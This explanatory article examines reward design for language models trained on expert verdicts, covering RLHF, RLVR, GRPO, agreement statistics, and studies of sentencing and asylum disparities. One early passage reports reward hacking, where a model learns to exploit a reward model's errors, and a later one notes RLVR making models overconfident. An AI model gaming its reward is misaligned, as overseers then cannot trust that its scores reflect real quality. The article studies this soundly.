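# Reward design when expert normative judgments disagree

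## Expert verdicts as training rewards, and how disagreement is measured

Reward design is the part of machine learning concerned with the score that a system learns to raise. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes an answer, some procedure scores the whole answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second model that imitates human opinions, or from an automatic comparison with a stored answer.

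In law, asylum, banking supervision and clinical safety, the reference answer is usually an expert's decision, such as a judge's eighteen-month sentence, an examiner's rating of a bank as unsound, or a psychiatrist's judgment that a chatbot's reply is dangerous. When developers use such a decision as training or test data, it becomes a normative label, meaning an expert's recorded judgment about what ought to be done or whether something meets a standard. Developers can easily compare a model's answers with these labels, but the comparison doesn't reflect that another qualified expert, given the same file, might well have decided differently.

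### Human feedback and checkable answers

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI applied it to its model GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same request. The researchers used these rankings to fit a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate an answer, and then adjusted the language model so that its answers received higher predicted ratings. They caution that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves. They left for further work how such models behave where people disagree about the desired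 behavior.

A reward model predicts human opinion imperfectly, and a language model trained on its scores can learn to exploit its mistakes, which is called reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives this as a reason for using no learned reward model on reasoning tasks. Instead, the company had its model put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, where a program could compare it with the known result, and ran the model's code against prepared tests. Accuracy on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

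This second method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, which replaces the reward model with a function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The training set held roughly 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions that a program can check were followed. Adding a reward model's scores to these rewards seemed to make the results noisier. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes RLVR, which optimizes against signals that a machine can check, from RLHF, which optimizes against a model of human preference.

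DeepSeek already used normative labels in its pipeline. The company collected 106,000 prompts with answers marked "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines and trained a reward model on them. The proposal discussed here goes further and uses the expert's verdict itself as the answer key.

### How one label moves the model

DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. The model answers a question several times (16 times for DeepSeek-R1), and each answer receives a reward. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

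advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how much the model can change in one step.

If two of eight attempts at a problem are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.73 and each wrong one (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 = −0.58. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation is also the factor that scales the update. It is highest, at 0.5, when half the attempts are correct, and zero when all eight are right or all eight are wrong, since there is then nothing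 to compare. Dividing by the standard deviation is contested because it gives extra weight to questions on which the attempts hardly vary, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, and some variants drop it.

Suppose the eight answers are recommendations on an asylum claim, two for granting it and six for refusing. If the officer on file granted the claim, the two grants receive +1.73 and the six refusals −0.58, as before. If the file had gone to a colleague who refused the claim, the refusals would receive +0.58 and the grants −1.73. The two updates are equally strong but point in opposite directions. These values are the same whether nineteen officers in twenty would have granted the claim or only eleven, because the formula measures the spread among the model's own answers, not among experts.

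A case with one verdict has a single-answer label, whether that verdict is the only one on record, a majority vote or an average. Over many cases, rewarding a model for matching such labels favours the answer that most experts give, and an answer that reported the experts' split would earn no reward because it would match no label. Tu and colleagues find that RLVR tends to make models abstain less and express more confidence, sometimes in wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 left 81 factual questions unanswered, compared with 480 for its predecessor, but it was also more accurate on the questions both models attempted. Similar side effects occur under other kinds of training.

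### What makes a reward verifiable

Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that the better a task's solutions can be checked, the easier it is to train a model on that task. It lists several properties that help, including that everyone agrees what a good solution is, that checking takes seconds and works on many solutions at once, and that the result tracks quality closely. Mathematics does well on all of these. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names algebra software and the proof checkers Lean and Isabelle as verifiers, alongside test suites for code and the final result in games. Any competent reader, whatever their rank, can find a misprint in a mathematics answer key by reworking the problem.

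A recorded verdict has only the mechanical half of these properties. A program can compare "grant" with "grant" instantly and repeatedly, so a reward built on verdicts is verifiable in the technical sense that it checks an answer against a fixed target without asking for anyone's opinion at that moment. But there is no agreement on what a good solution is, so passing the check is not closely linked to being right. A verdict also can't be recalculated like a sum. An appeal court may replace it, but only with another verdict, whose authority comes from the court's position. A clinician's verdict is a little easier to check, because the patient may later come to harm or not, but nobody observes what would have happened under the opposite advice.

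A court's decision is a matter of record, but what the court should have decided may be disputed for decades. Comparing a model's answers with the record checks only whether they match the court's decisions, so a model trained this way learns to forecast decisions. Whether it also learns what the law requires depends on how good those decisions were.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes this point. Subjective disagreement adds no noise to a verifier's reward when the task involves none, but when it involves some, no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate, because a fixed rule gives a single mark to an answer that some experts would accept and others reject.

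Attempts to extend reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) beyond mathematics have mostly avoided the problem of expert disagreement. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied RLVR to medicine, psychology, economics and other subjects, using 638,000 college-level examination questions with expert-written answers, and its models improved. But people who set examinations look for questions with one defensible answer, and the cases that reach a judge or a psychiatrist are not selected this way.

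### Measuring disagreement

In this invented example, three judges read the same six case files, and each sets a prison term in months for every offender, with 0 meaning no prison.

| Offender | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| 6 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| Average | 8 | 10 | 15 |

The agreement rate is the probability that two experts drawn at random give the same verdict on the same case. If the verdict is only whether the offender goes to prison, every pair of judges agrees on offenders 4, 5 and 6, and one pair in three agrees on offenders 1, 2 and 3. The average agreement rate over the six cases is 67%.

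A related figure, the agreement ceiling, is the highest accuracy any model could achieve when tested against a randomly drawn judge. Here it is 83%, because the best fixed answer matches two of the three judges for each of the first three offenders and all three judges for the others.

Some agreement would occur even if the judges ignored the files. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, subtracts it:

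kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Judges A and B each imprison four of six offenders. If they decided independently, they would both imprison with probability 4/6 × 4/6 and both spare with probability 2/6 × 2/6, so they would agree 56% of the time. They actually agree on four of the six cases, or 67%, so kappa is (0.67 − 0.56) / 0.44 = 0.25. Judge C imprisons everyone. A and C also agree on four of the six cases, but this is the amount of agreement expected by chance, so their kappa is 0.

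The gap between raw agreement and kappa grows when one verdict is rare. Suppose two reviewers mark 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. Both mark 90 as safe and 2 as unsafe, and each marks 4 others as unsafe that the other marks as safe. They agree on 92 answers, but because each marks 94% as safe, chance agreement is 89% and kappa is 0.29. If the verdicts were balanced, with 46 answers safe to both, 46 unsafe to both and the same 8 disputes, kappa would be 0.84. Kappa is low in the first case because the reviewers agreed on only two of the ten answers that either thought unsafe, and finding such answers is presumably the purpose of the review. This is a problem for a reward based on matching a reviewer's verdicts, because a model that called every answer safe would match either reviewer 94% of the time, more often than the reviewers match each other.

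The usual measure of agreement on quantities such as prison terms is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the verdicts that comes from differences between the cases. A standard analysis of variance on the table attributes 71.2 units of variance to the offenders, 11.2 to the judges' different averages and 10.8 to everything else. The intraclass correlation is therefore 71.2 / 93.2, or 0.76, which most people would call respectable. Without the three serious offenders, the same calculation on the first three rows gives 0. The judges and their habits are the same, but the mix of cases has changed, so a figure computed over a whole docket can give very little information about the disputed part of it.

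Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, explains which agreement statistic fits which study design. Cohen's kappa requires the same two raters on every item, while other coefficients allow larger or changing panels. Caban also warns against the common scale that calls a kappa above 0.61 "substantial", because it was made for behavioral research and has no special authority elsewhere. More fundamentally, a high kappa is evidence of agreement only on the question the raters were asked. Su and colleagues report a kappa above 0.88 between two AI graders, language models that score another model's answers. Those graders agreed on whether an answer matched the expert's reference, which is not evidence that a second expert would have written the same reference.

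All these measures need at least two verdicts on the same case. Most trial courts assign one judge to each case, so researchers can only put bounds on the agreement rate.

### Where the variation comes from

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide the unwanted variation in professional judgments into parts. They use "level noise" for a leniency difference, which is a stable gap between experts in how often or how severely they decide one way. For example, Judge C averages 15 months and Judge A averages 8.

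Judges with the same overall severity can still disagree about particular cases. A and B imprison equally often, but A imprisons offender 3 and not offender 2, while B does the reverse. One of them may take a weapon more seriously and the other a previous record. If such a difference is stable, it reflects the expert's outlook. If the same judge would decide the same file differently on another day, it is inconsistency over time, which the book calls occasion noise. The 10.8 units of leftover variance in the table include both, and separating them would require showing a judge the same file twice, far enough apart for the judge to forget the first reading.

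These components of disagreement need different treatment when verdicts are used as a reward. Averaging an expert's repeated judgments of the same case removes inconsistency over time, which nobody has a reason to preserve. A designer can estimate differences in leniency, but has to choose the right level of severity before correcting for them. Stable differences over particular cases are the hardest to handle, because they may reflect a considered view of what matters, which averaging would discard.

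### Three readings of the same split

Whether variation in expert verdicts is unwanted depends on what we think the experts are disagreeing about. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that even hard cases generally have a right answer. In "Hard Cases" (1975) and *Law's Empire* (1986), he imagined Hercules, a superhuman judge who decides each case by the principles that best fit and justify the law as a whole. On this view, when two ordinary judges disagree, at least one is mistaken, so each label is a noisy measurement of the truth and it makes sense to combine labels. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 78% of the time. The gain shrinks or disappears if they share training or a prejudice, and Dworkin would not have accepted a majority vote as proof anyway. His view implies that the reward should depend on the quality of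 the argument as well as the number of votes.

H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), described rules as having a settled core and an uncertain fringe. A ban on vehicles in the park plainly covers a car but may leave open whether it covers a toy car or a bicycle. A judge who must decide such a case exercises discretion, and two judges can decide it differently without either making an error. A reward based on this view would give full marks to every verdict the standard permits and none to the rest. Training on one recorded verdict instead teaches the model that the law required that verdict when the law only permitted it. In practice, it is hard to tell which verdicts are permitted. The label distribution, meaning the share of qualified experts who would give each verdict, is only weak evidence, since a verdict that one expert in twenty would give may be a legitimate minority view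 or a mistake. Choosing a label to fill a gap in a rule also raises a question of authority. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that applying legal terms is inherently normative and that crowdsourcing their meaning lacks democratic legitimacy, and an engineer who chooses the label is open to a similar complaint.

Experts may also disagree because two values conflict. One psychiatrist would break a patient's confidence to prevent a possible suicide, while another would keep it so that the patient goes on talking. Both considerations apply, and philosophers such as Joseph Raz have argued that some values can't be weighed on a common scale. In such cases, a majority vote makes one group's priorities the standard for everyone, and an average can be worse because it may describe a compromise that no expert would defend. The natural design is to score each value separately,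 or to keep the label distribution with a record of who gave which verdict and why. Someone must then choose whose values to include and how much weight to give them.

Verdict counts alone are not enough to distinguish these three readings, and a single set of cases is likely to include examples of all of them. Further evidence can help a little. Experts who converge after comparing reasons were probably correcting errors, whereas disagreement that persists after experts agree on every fact probably has another source.

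### Uncertainty within one judge

Cox (2023), in *Super-Dicta*, describes judges who know all the relevant facts, laws and theories of adjudication and still do not know how they ought to decide. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls this normative uncertainty and distinguishes it from disagreement because a judge sitting alone can have it. Cox also argues against the usual engineering response, which is to pick the most plausible theory and build it in.

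Cox first imagines a judge who gives 51% credence to a theory on which either ruling is acceptable, and 49% to one on which ruling for the defendant is a mistake. Ruling for the plaintiff is safe on both theories, but a machine that follows only the theory with the higher credence might rule for the defendant. In Cox's second case, the judge gives 90% credence to a theory on which ruling for the plaintiff is a minor mistake, and 10% to one on which ruling for the defendant is a huge mistake. A sensible judge may follow the 10% theory to avoid the larger mistake. Cox concedes that nobody has a general method for such choices, since the sizes of mistakes may not be comparable across theories.

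If conscientious judges decide this way, a recorded verdict is a poor guide to what the judge believed. A ruling made with 51% confidence looks the same on record as one made with 99%, and a ruling that followed a theory the judge thought unlikely, because of the stakes, looks like an endorsement of that theory. Cox adds that a rational judge will generally leave the doubt out of the written opinion, so the text usually doesn't show it either. A reward based on a proper scoring rule can train the model to give a probability instead of a verdict, but the model then learns the frequency of verdicts. An even split could come from ten judges sure of granting and ten sure of refusing, or from twenty judges who were all in doubt.

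## Judges who sentenced the same offenders on paper

Most cases have only one judge, so in the 1970s researchers in the United States gave many federal judges the same files to compare their sentences. Federal law at the time usually set only a maximum sentence for each crime, and judges could choose almost anything below it. Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York quoted by the Harvard law professor Crystal Yang, complained that such powers were "terrifying and intolerable" in a society that professes devotion to the rule of law. Frankel later chaired the subcommittee that organized the first of these experiments.

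### Fifty judges and twenty files

In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974), 50 judges sentenced the same offenders on paper. They were all 43 active trial judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and seven senior colleagues. They worked from presentence reports, the accounts of the crime and the offender that probation officers write for the court. Twenty of the reports came from real cases, with names and dates changed, and the organizers had asked for cases that would not strike a judge as unusual. The judges gave between 39 and 49 usable sentences for each report. Five of the twenty cases show the range of sentences.

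| Offense | Most severe | Median | Least severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 20 years in prison, $65,000 fine | 10 years in prison, $50,000 fine | 3 years in prison |
| Bank robbery | 18 years in prison, $5,000 fine | 10 years in prison | 5 years in prison |
| Theft from interstate commerce | 7½ years in prison | 3 years in prison | 4 years' probation |
| Counterfeiting | 18 months in prison | 5 years' probation | 2 years' probation |
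| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years in prison | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |

The sentences varied widely even when the extremes are ignored. In the extortion case, twelve judges gave 15 years or more and twelve gave 8 years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison at all. In the other four, every judge chose prison.

Partridge and Eldridge print the sentences at fixed places in each ranking (the sixth most severe, the twelfth, the median and so on), which gives a range for the number of judges who chose prison in each case. Across the twenty files, the average agreement rate on prison is between 68% and 78%, and the agreement ceiling is between 73% and 86%. If a model were tested on these files against a randomly drawn judge, it would be marked wrong at least one time in seven on the question of prison alone,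 however well it understood sentencing.

Most of the disagreement was about particular offenders, and differences in the judges' overall leniency contributed little. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges from 1 (most severe) to 50 on each of the thirteen cases that had received at least 45 sentences. Only three judges were consistently at one end. Twenty-nine had an average rank within three places of the middle, and 26 of those 29 were among the ten most severe in at least one case and among the ten least severe in another. One judge gave the second-harshest sentence in one case and the most lenient in another.

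Other factors did not explain the disagreement either. Judges with long experience disagreed as widely as new ones. In Brooklyn, judges routinely consulted two colleagues before sentencing, yet the sentences they chose separately in the experiment still differed widely. In ten further files, the researchers varied one fact at a time, such as whether the offender was addicted to heroin or had pleaded guilty. They concluded that settling how judges should treat these facts would hardly narrow the range of sentences, with a possible exception for a special sentence available to young offenders. They considered the data compatible with fifty judges each following a rational and consistent approach that differed from judge to judge.

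The sentences were hypothetical, and Partridge and Eldridge worried that the judges had taken less care than they would in court. A few of the sentences were unlawful, which suggests that some had. But sentences varied about as much among experienced judges sentencing familiar crimes, where carelessness should matter least. Giving every judge the same report on each offender also removed a source of variation, since in practice two probation officers may describe the same offender differently. On balance, Partridge and Eldridge thought the experiment approximated the courtroom reasonably well.

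### Sixteen invented cases

Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, extended the method to the whole country. In autumn 1979, interviewers visited 264 federal judges and showed them sixteen short descriptions, each of a bank robbery or a fraud. The main analysis uses 208 of the judges. Each description gave seven facts, including the offender's age and record, the sum involved and whether the offender had pleaded guilty. The researchers set each fact at one of two extremes (no previous arrests, for example, or twelve arrests and four convictions) and balanced the combinations to estimate the effect of each fact separately. They asked the judges how long the offender should actually serve, which took parole out of the calculation.

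The average prison term was seven years. Two judges drawn at random differed by more than three and a half years on the same case, according to *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Legislative History of the Comprehensive Crime Control Act of 1983* (1983) reports that all the judges chose prison in only 3 of the 16 cases. In one fraud case the average term was 8.5 years and the longest was life. In another case the average was 1.1 years and the longest was 15 years.

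Clancy and colleagues then attributed 45% of the variation in prison terms to differences between the cases and 21% to differences in the judges' overall severity. The remaining 34% was interaction between judge and case, and 22.8 points of that came from judges weighing the same fact differently. They differed most over the type of crime, because they had quite different views of how serious fraud is compared with bank robbery. Overall severity mattered more here than in the Second Circuit, but it still accounted for less than half of the disagreement between judges.

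The intraclass correlation calculated from the published sums of squares is about 0.46, compared with 0.76 for the invented table of three judges and six offenders in the previous section. The real figure is lower even though the researchers made their cases differ as much as they could, which normally raises the statistic.

Much of the disagreement seems to have been about what punishment is for. The interviewers asked each judge to name the main goal of the sentence in four of the cases. More than half of those asked named the same goal in only four of the sixteen cases. Where the choice of goal made a significant difference to the prison term, judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets usually gave the longest terms and judges who hoped for rehabilitation the shortest. The judges named their goals after passing sentence, so some may have been explaining a decision they had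 reached on other grounds. Still, the split looks more like the conflict of values described earlier than like measurement error.

Clancy and colleagues also asked judges how severe they found various combinations of prison, supervision and fines. The answers varied so much that equal sentences, which would be identical labels in a training set, could conceal disagreement. A judge who thinks a crime is serious and three years is a heavy punishment may give the same sentence as a colleague who thinks the crime is minor and three years is light.

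### The objection that nothing was at stake

*Noise in Judicial Decision-Making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) compared the sentences that 232 candidates for the Polish judiciary gave the same offender in an examination. The candidates had six and a half hours to read a court file of more than 100 pages, pass sentence and justify it at length, and their careers depended on the mark. They therefore had more information, and more reason to think hard, than a busy judge sentencing an imaginary robber from seven facts on a card.

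According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, 54% of the candidates chose a suspended prison term, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Two candidates drawn at random would have chosen the same type of sentence only about 39% of the time, and no fixed answer could have matched more than 54% of them. Those who chose the same type often differed on the amount, with prison terms running from a few months to several years. The candidates were at the start of their careers, and older judges might agree more, although the Second Circuit results give little reason to expect it. Because this was an examination, the candidates also had a motive to guess what the examiner wanted, which should have made their answers more alike.

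### The federal guidelines

The Senate Judiciary Committee called the variation in the 1974 study "astounding" and used both American studies to argue for reform. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 abolished federal parole and created the United States Sentencing Commission to write guidelines, which took effect in November 1987.

Under the guidelines, a judge first works out an offense level from 1 to 43, adding points for factors such as a weapon or a large loss and subtracting points for a minor role. The judge then places the offender in one of six criminal-history categories. A table gives a range in months for each combination, and by law the top of a prison range can exceed the bottom by only 25% or six months, whichever is greater. A judge could go outside the range for a circumstance that the Commission had not adequately considered, and the losing side could then appeal.

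The Commission had to fill in the sentencing table without an agreed theory of punishment. It started from past practice, using data from some 10,000 presentence investigations, and adjusted the results, often upward. The numbers therefore began largely as an average of the same sentences whose variation had caused the complaints. A developer who combines many judges' sentences into one label per case does something similar, though usually without a statute or a public hearing.

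Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback compared judges in the same courthouses, where cases are assigned at random, and found that the federal sentencing guidelines modestly reduced disparity between judges. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report in *Noise* that the expected difference between two judges' average sentences fell from 4.9 months (17%) in 1986–87 to 3.9 months (11%) in 1988–93.

These gaps are much smaller than the three and a half years of the 1981 experiment, but the two figures measure different things. In court, judges sentence different people, so researchers can only compare each judge's average over a large caseload. Two judges who disagree about every offender will have the same average if their harsh and lenient decisions cancel out, as they mostly did in the Second Circuit. Courthouse data therefore show differences in overall leniency but miss most other disagreement. It is hard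 to tell whether the guidelines also reduced disagreement about particular offenders, although a narrow range must have limited it wherever judges calculated the range in the same way.

Guidelines can be hard to apply consistently. Before 1984 the Parole Commission had its own, and the Senate committee cites a test in which government auditors gave 30 cases to 35 of the Commission's hearing examiners. In 28 of the cases, the examiners' release dates varied by more than a year. The auditors also found mistakes in applying the guidelines in 53% of the cases they studied.

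### After *Booker*

In *United States v. Booker* (2005) the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because they required judges to raise sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court kept the guidelines but made them advisory. Judges must still calculate the range but may then depart from it if they give reasons. In *Gall v. United States* (2007) the Court told appeal courts to defer to those departures.

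In 2006 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, told Congress that the average sentence had been 57 months before the ruling and was 58 months after it. But an average doesn't measure how much judges differ from one another. Yang examined nearly 400,000 defendants and found that these differences had grown. According to the summary of the results in *Noise*, being assigned a relatively harsh judge instead of an average one had added 2.8 months to a sentence under the mandatory guidelines, and added twice that once the guidelines were advisory. In *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019), the Commission compared judges within 30 cities from 2005 to 2017 and reported that in most of them the length of a sentence depended increasingly on which judge had the case.

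Most studies of the two rulings, however, have found no increase in unwarranted disparity, a term that also covers differences by race and between districts. Both findings can be true because judges' sentences can diverge without any group of defendants receiving harsher sentences on average.

The Commission has since moved further toward discretion, at least formally. Amendments that took effect in November 2025 removed most of the guidelines' list of grounds for departure. Judges now calculate the range and then go straight to the general factors in the statute. Since judges had largely stopped using the listed grounds, the practical effect may be small.

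### What uniformity cost

The Senate committee had promised that nobody would apply the guidelines "in a mechanistic fashion", and expected them to make sentences more individual. Many judges and scholars thought the opposite had happened. In drug cases the weight of the drugs largely determined the offense level, so a courier paid a few hundred dollars started at the same level as the owner of the shipment, with a limited reduction for a minor role. Under the guidelines, an offender's age, education and family ties were also "not ordinarily relevant". In 1992 the law professor Stephen Schulhofer argued that the main problem with the new system was excessive uniformity. Two offenders could receive the same sentence because the sentencing table didn't account for the differences between them, and this would have appeared as a success in a study of disparity.

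The charge strongly affected the sentencing range, so some discretion moved from judges, who explain their decisions in open court, to prosecutors, who usually don't explain theirs.

A rule can also be applied uniformly and still be wrong. For years federal law treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder, and the sentencing guidelines followed this ratio. In *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007) the Supreme Court allowed judges who disagreed with the ratio to sentence below the guideline range, and in 2010 Congress cut the ratio to 18 to 1. Other pressures contributed to the change, including years of criticism from the Sentencing Commission itself. But a system that counted every departure from the guidelines as error would have disregarded the judges' objections.

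### Noise or discretion

Sunstein argues that variation in sentencing is unfair to defendants. On the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains, he describes a system in which one judge gives the maximum sentence for a drug offense and another gives the minimum, and he calls it a lottery. The offender has done nothing to deserve the harsher judge, and a sentence that is too short for one person doesn't make up for one that is too long for another.

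The legal blog Simple Justice's *The Sound of Uniqueness* (2021) grants that the point is valuable but objects to the word "noise" and to statistical remedies. A good legal argument supports this objection. Noise is scatter around a correct value, as when a cheap scale gives three different readings of the same weight, but sentencing has no agreed correct value. The 1984 reform lists just punishment, deterrence, protection of the public and rehabilitation as purposes of a sentence without ranking them, so two judges who rank them differently may both be obeying the law.

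Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would answer, without relying on a correct value, that if the purposes conflict, a legislature or commission should set the priority openly rather than let it depend on which judge is assigned to each case. They respond in *Noise* to the complaint that rules are crude by arguing that a crude rule is a reason to look for a better way to reduce noise, such as averaging independent judgments or structuring the decision. Defenders of discretion can reply that the Commission could have set priorities but used past averages instead, and that some of what matters about an offender can be seen only in the courtroom.

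The experiments settle less of this dispute than both sides suggest. Neither American study showed a judge the same file twice, so neither can separate differences in judges' considered views from each judge's inconsistency over time, which hardly anyone would defend as discretion. Judges' sentences were linked to their sentencing goals, and judges gave consistent weight to particular facts. Both findings suggest that a good part of the disagreement was considered, though nobody knows how much.

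### The same appeal before 31 judges and GPT-4o

A single language model can judge every defendant. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in that role, using an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier run with 31 US federal judges. The judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal in an international war crimes case. Spamann and Klöhn prepared four versions of the case, varying whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether an earlier decision supported the conviction or weighed against it.

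Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than how sympathetic the defendant was. Among the judges, the precedent had no detectable effect, but the share who upheld the conviction was about 45 percentage points higher for the unsympathetic defendant. Their written reasons discussed precedent and policy and left out the defendant's character. GPT-4o followed the precedent, and the defendant's portrayal did not affect its decisions, much as with law students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various instructions but could not make it decide more like the judges. They concluded that the model was a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the rule and disregards the person.

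There is a good case that the model did better than the judges on one point. A consideration that judges leave out of their reasons is hard to defend as legitimate discretion, and the human result looks more like bias than a considered minority view. The evidence is thin, though, because the 31 judges were split among four versions, with about eight for each. The precedent was also weak, so a judge could reasonably have given it little weight.

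Running GPT-4o repeatedly on the same appeal is like asking one judge the same question many times. It shows how stable the model's answers are, but not whether a second qualified judge would agree, which is what the sentencing experiments measured. A court that relied on the model would remove the variation between judges, but any mistake the model made about precedent would then affect every defendant. Training a model on judicial opinions raises a further problem, because the written reasons in this experiment left out the one factor that had influenced the judges. A model trained to reproduce those reasons would learn a partly untrue account of the decisions.

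## Asylum judges in the United States

Asylum seekers in the United States must show that they have suffered persecution, or have a well-founded fear of it, because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. A judge who decides a claim either grants or refuses it. The Department of Justice publishes its case records, which include hundreds of thousands of these decisions. But a single judge makes each decision, so the records don't show how another judge would have decided the same case.

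An asylum officer from the Department of Homeland Security first interviews people who apply on their own initiative, known as affirmative applicants. If the officer doesn't grant the claim and the applicant has no other right to stay, the case goes to an immigration judge, who considers it afresh. People the government is already trying to deport can apply directly to the judge as a defense. In both kinds of case, Homeland Security lawyers argue the government's side before the judge. The Attorney General appoints the judges, who work for the Department of Justice. The Board of Immigration Appeals, in the same department, hears appeals before a case can reach an independent federal court.

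### Grant rates within one courthouse

In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) studied all four levels of this system. They obtained about 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers, 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, 126,000 by the Board and 4,215 by the federal courts of appeals. Asylum offices and immigration courts assign most cases at random, so colleagues in the same building should receive similar claims over time. The table covers immigration judges who each decided at least 50 claims from the nationality shown between January 2000 and August 2004.

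| Court and applicants | Lowest grant rate | Court average | Highest grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 30% | 88% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 67% | 96% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 36% | 81% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 52% | 84% |

In Miami, six judges granted Colombian claims at less than half the court's average rate, and five granted them at more than one and a half times that rate. These eleven were half of the judges compared.

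Asylum officers varied as much. In one regional office, their grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%, and one officer decided 273 Chinese claims and granted none. In another office, officers treated Ethiopian claims fairly consistently. However, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues exaggerate the difference between the offices by counting an officer as an outlier if the officer's rate was more than 50% above or below the office average. The first office granted 15% of Chinese claims on average, so an officer who granted 23% was an outlier. The second granted 72% of Ethiopian claims, so an officer who granted all of them would not have been an outlier.

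An asylum judge must decide whether the applicant's story, if true, meets the legal definition of a refugee, and whether the story is true. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues expected experienced adjudicators to differ little on the legal question and somewhat more on the factual one. The factual question has a right answer, even if nobody in the courtroom can establish it, so some of the disagreement must be error. This makes asylum different from sentencing, where much of the disagreement concerns the purpose of punishment.

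The decision also depends on how well the file was prepared. Judges granted 45.6% of claims from applicants with a lawyer or other representative and 16.3% of claims from those without one. Representatives may choose stronger cases, but they also find documents and expert witnesses. Two applicants in equal danger can therefore receive opposite labels even if all judges would rule the same way on the same file.

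Ramji-Nogales and colleagues noted that a judge whose grant rate is far from the average may be deciding fairly in a court where most other judges are too strict. They recommended better training and stronger appeals, and did not propose quotas.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked whether differences between applicants explained the gaps. Its report, *U.S. Asylum System* (2008), covered decisions from October 1994 to April 2007. After adjusting for nationality, legal representation and seven other factors, GAO still found that affirmative applicants in San Francisco were 12 times as likely to receive asylum as those in Atlanta. At GAO's suggestion, the Justice Department examined judges with unusual grant rates (21 it had identified itself and 17 identified by GAO) and trained all immigration judges on the disparities.

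GAO's *Variation Exists in Outcomes of Applications Across Immigration Courts and Judges* (2016) extended the analysis to September 2014. For an affirmative applicant with average characteristics, the auditors estimated a 13% chance of asylum before a judge near the strict end of the range and 60% before one near the lenient end. They could not adjust for the strength of the claim, because the case database doesn't record what happened to the applicant. Some judges they interviewed cited the discretion the law allows. For example, one judge may lawfully require documents to support credible and detailed testimony, while another accepts the testimony alone.

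### What two grant rates imply about disagreement

These figures don't measure how often judges agree. Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, object that earlier researchers inferred widespread disagreement from differences in grant rates, which are a separate quantity. Two judges who each grant half of the same set of cases could agree on every case or on none, depending on which ones each judge grants.

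Grant rates do put limits on disagreement, however. Suppose two judges would grant shares p and q of the same set of cases, where p is the smaller share, and let a be the share that both would grant. The first judge alone would grant p − a of the cases and the second alone q − a, so:

disagreement = (p − a) + (q − a) = p + q − 2a

The overlap a can't be larger than p, since the first judge grants no more than that. It can't be negative either, and if p and q add up to more than 1, the two sets of grants must overlap by at least p + q − 1. Putting these limits into the formula gives:

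q − p ≤ disagreement ≤ the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q

Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, proves this result and shows that nothing narrower follows from the two rates alone.

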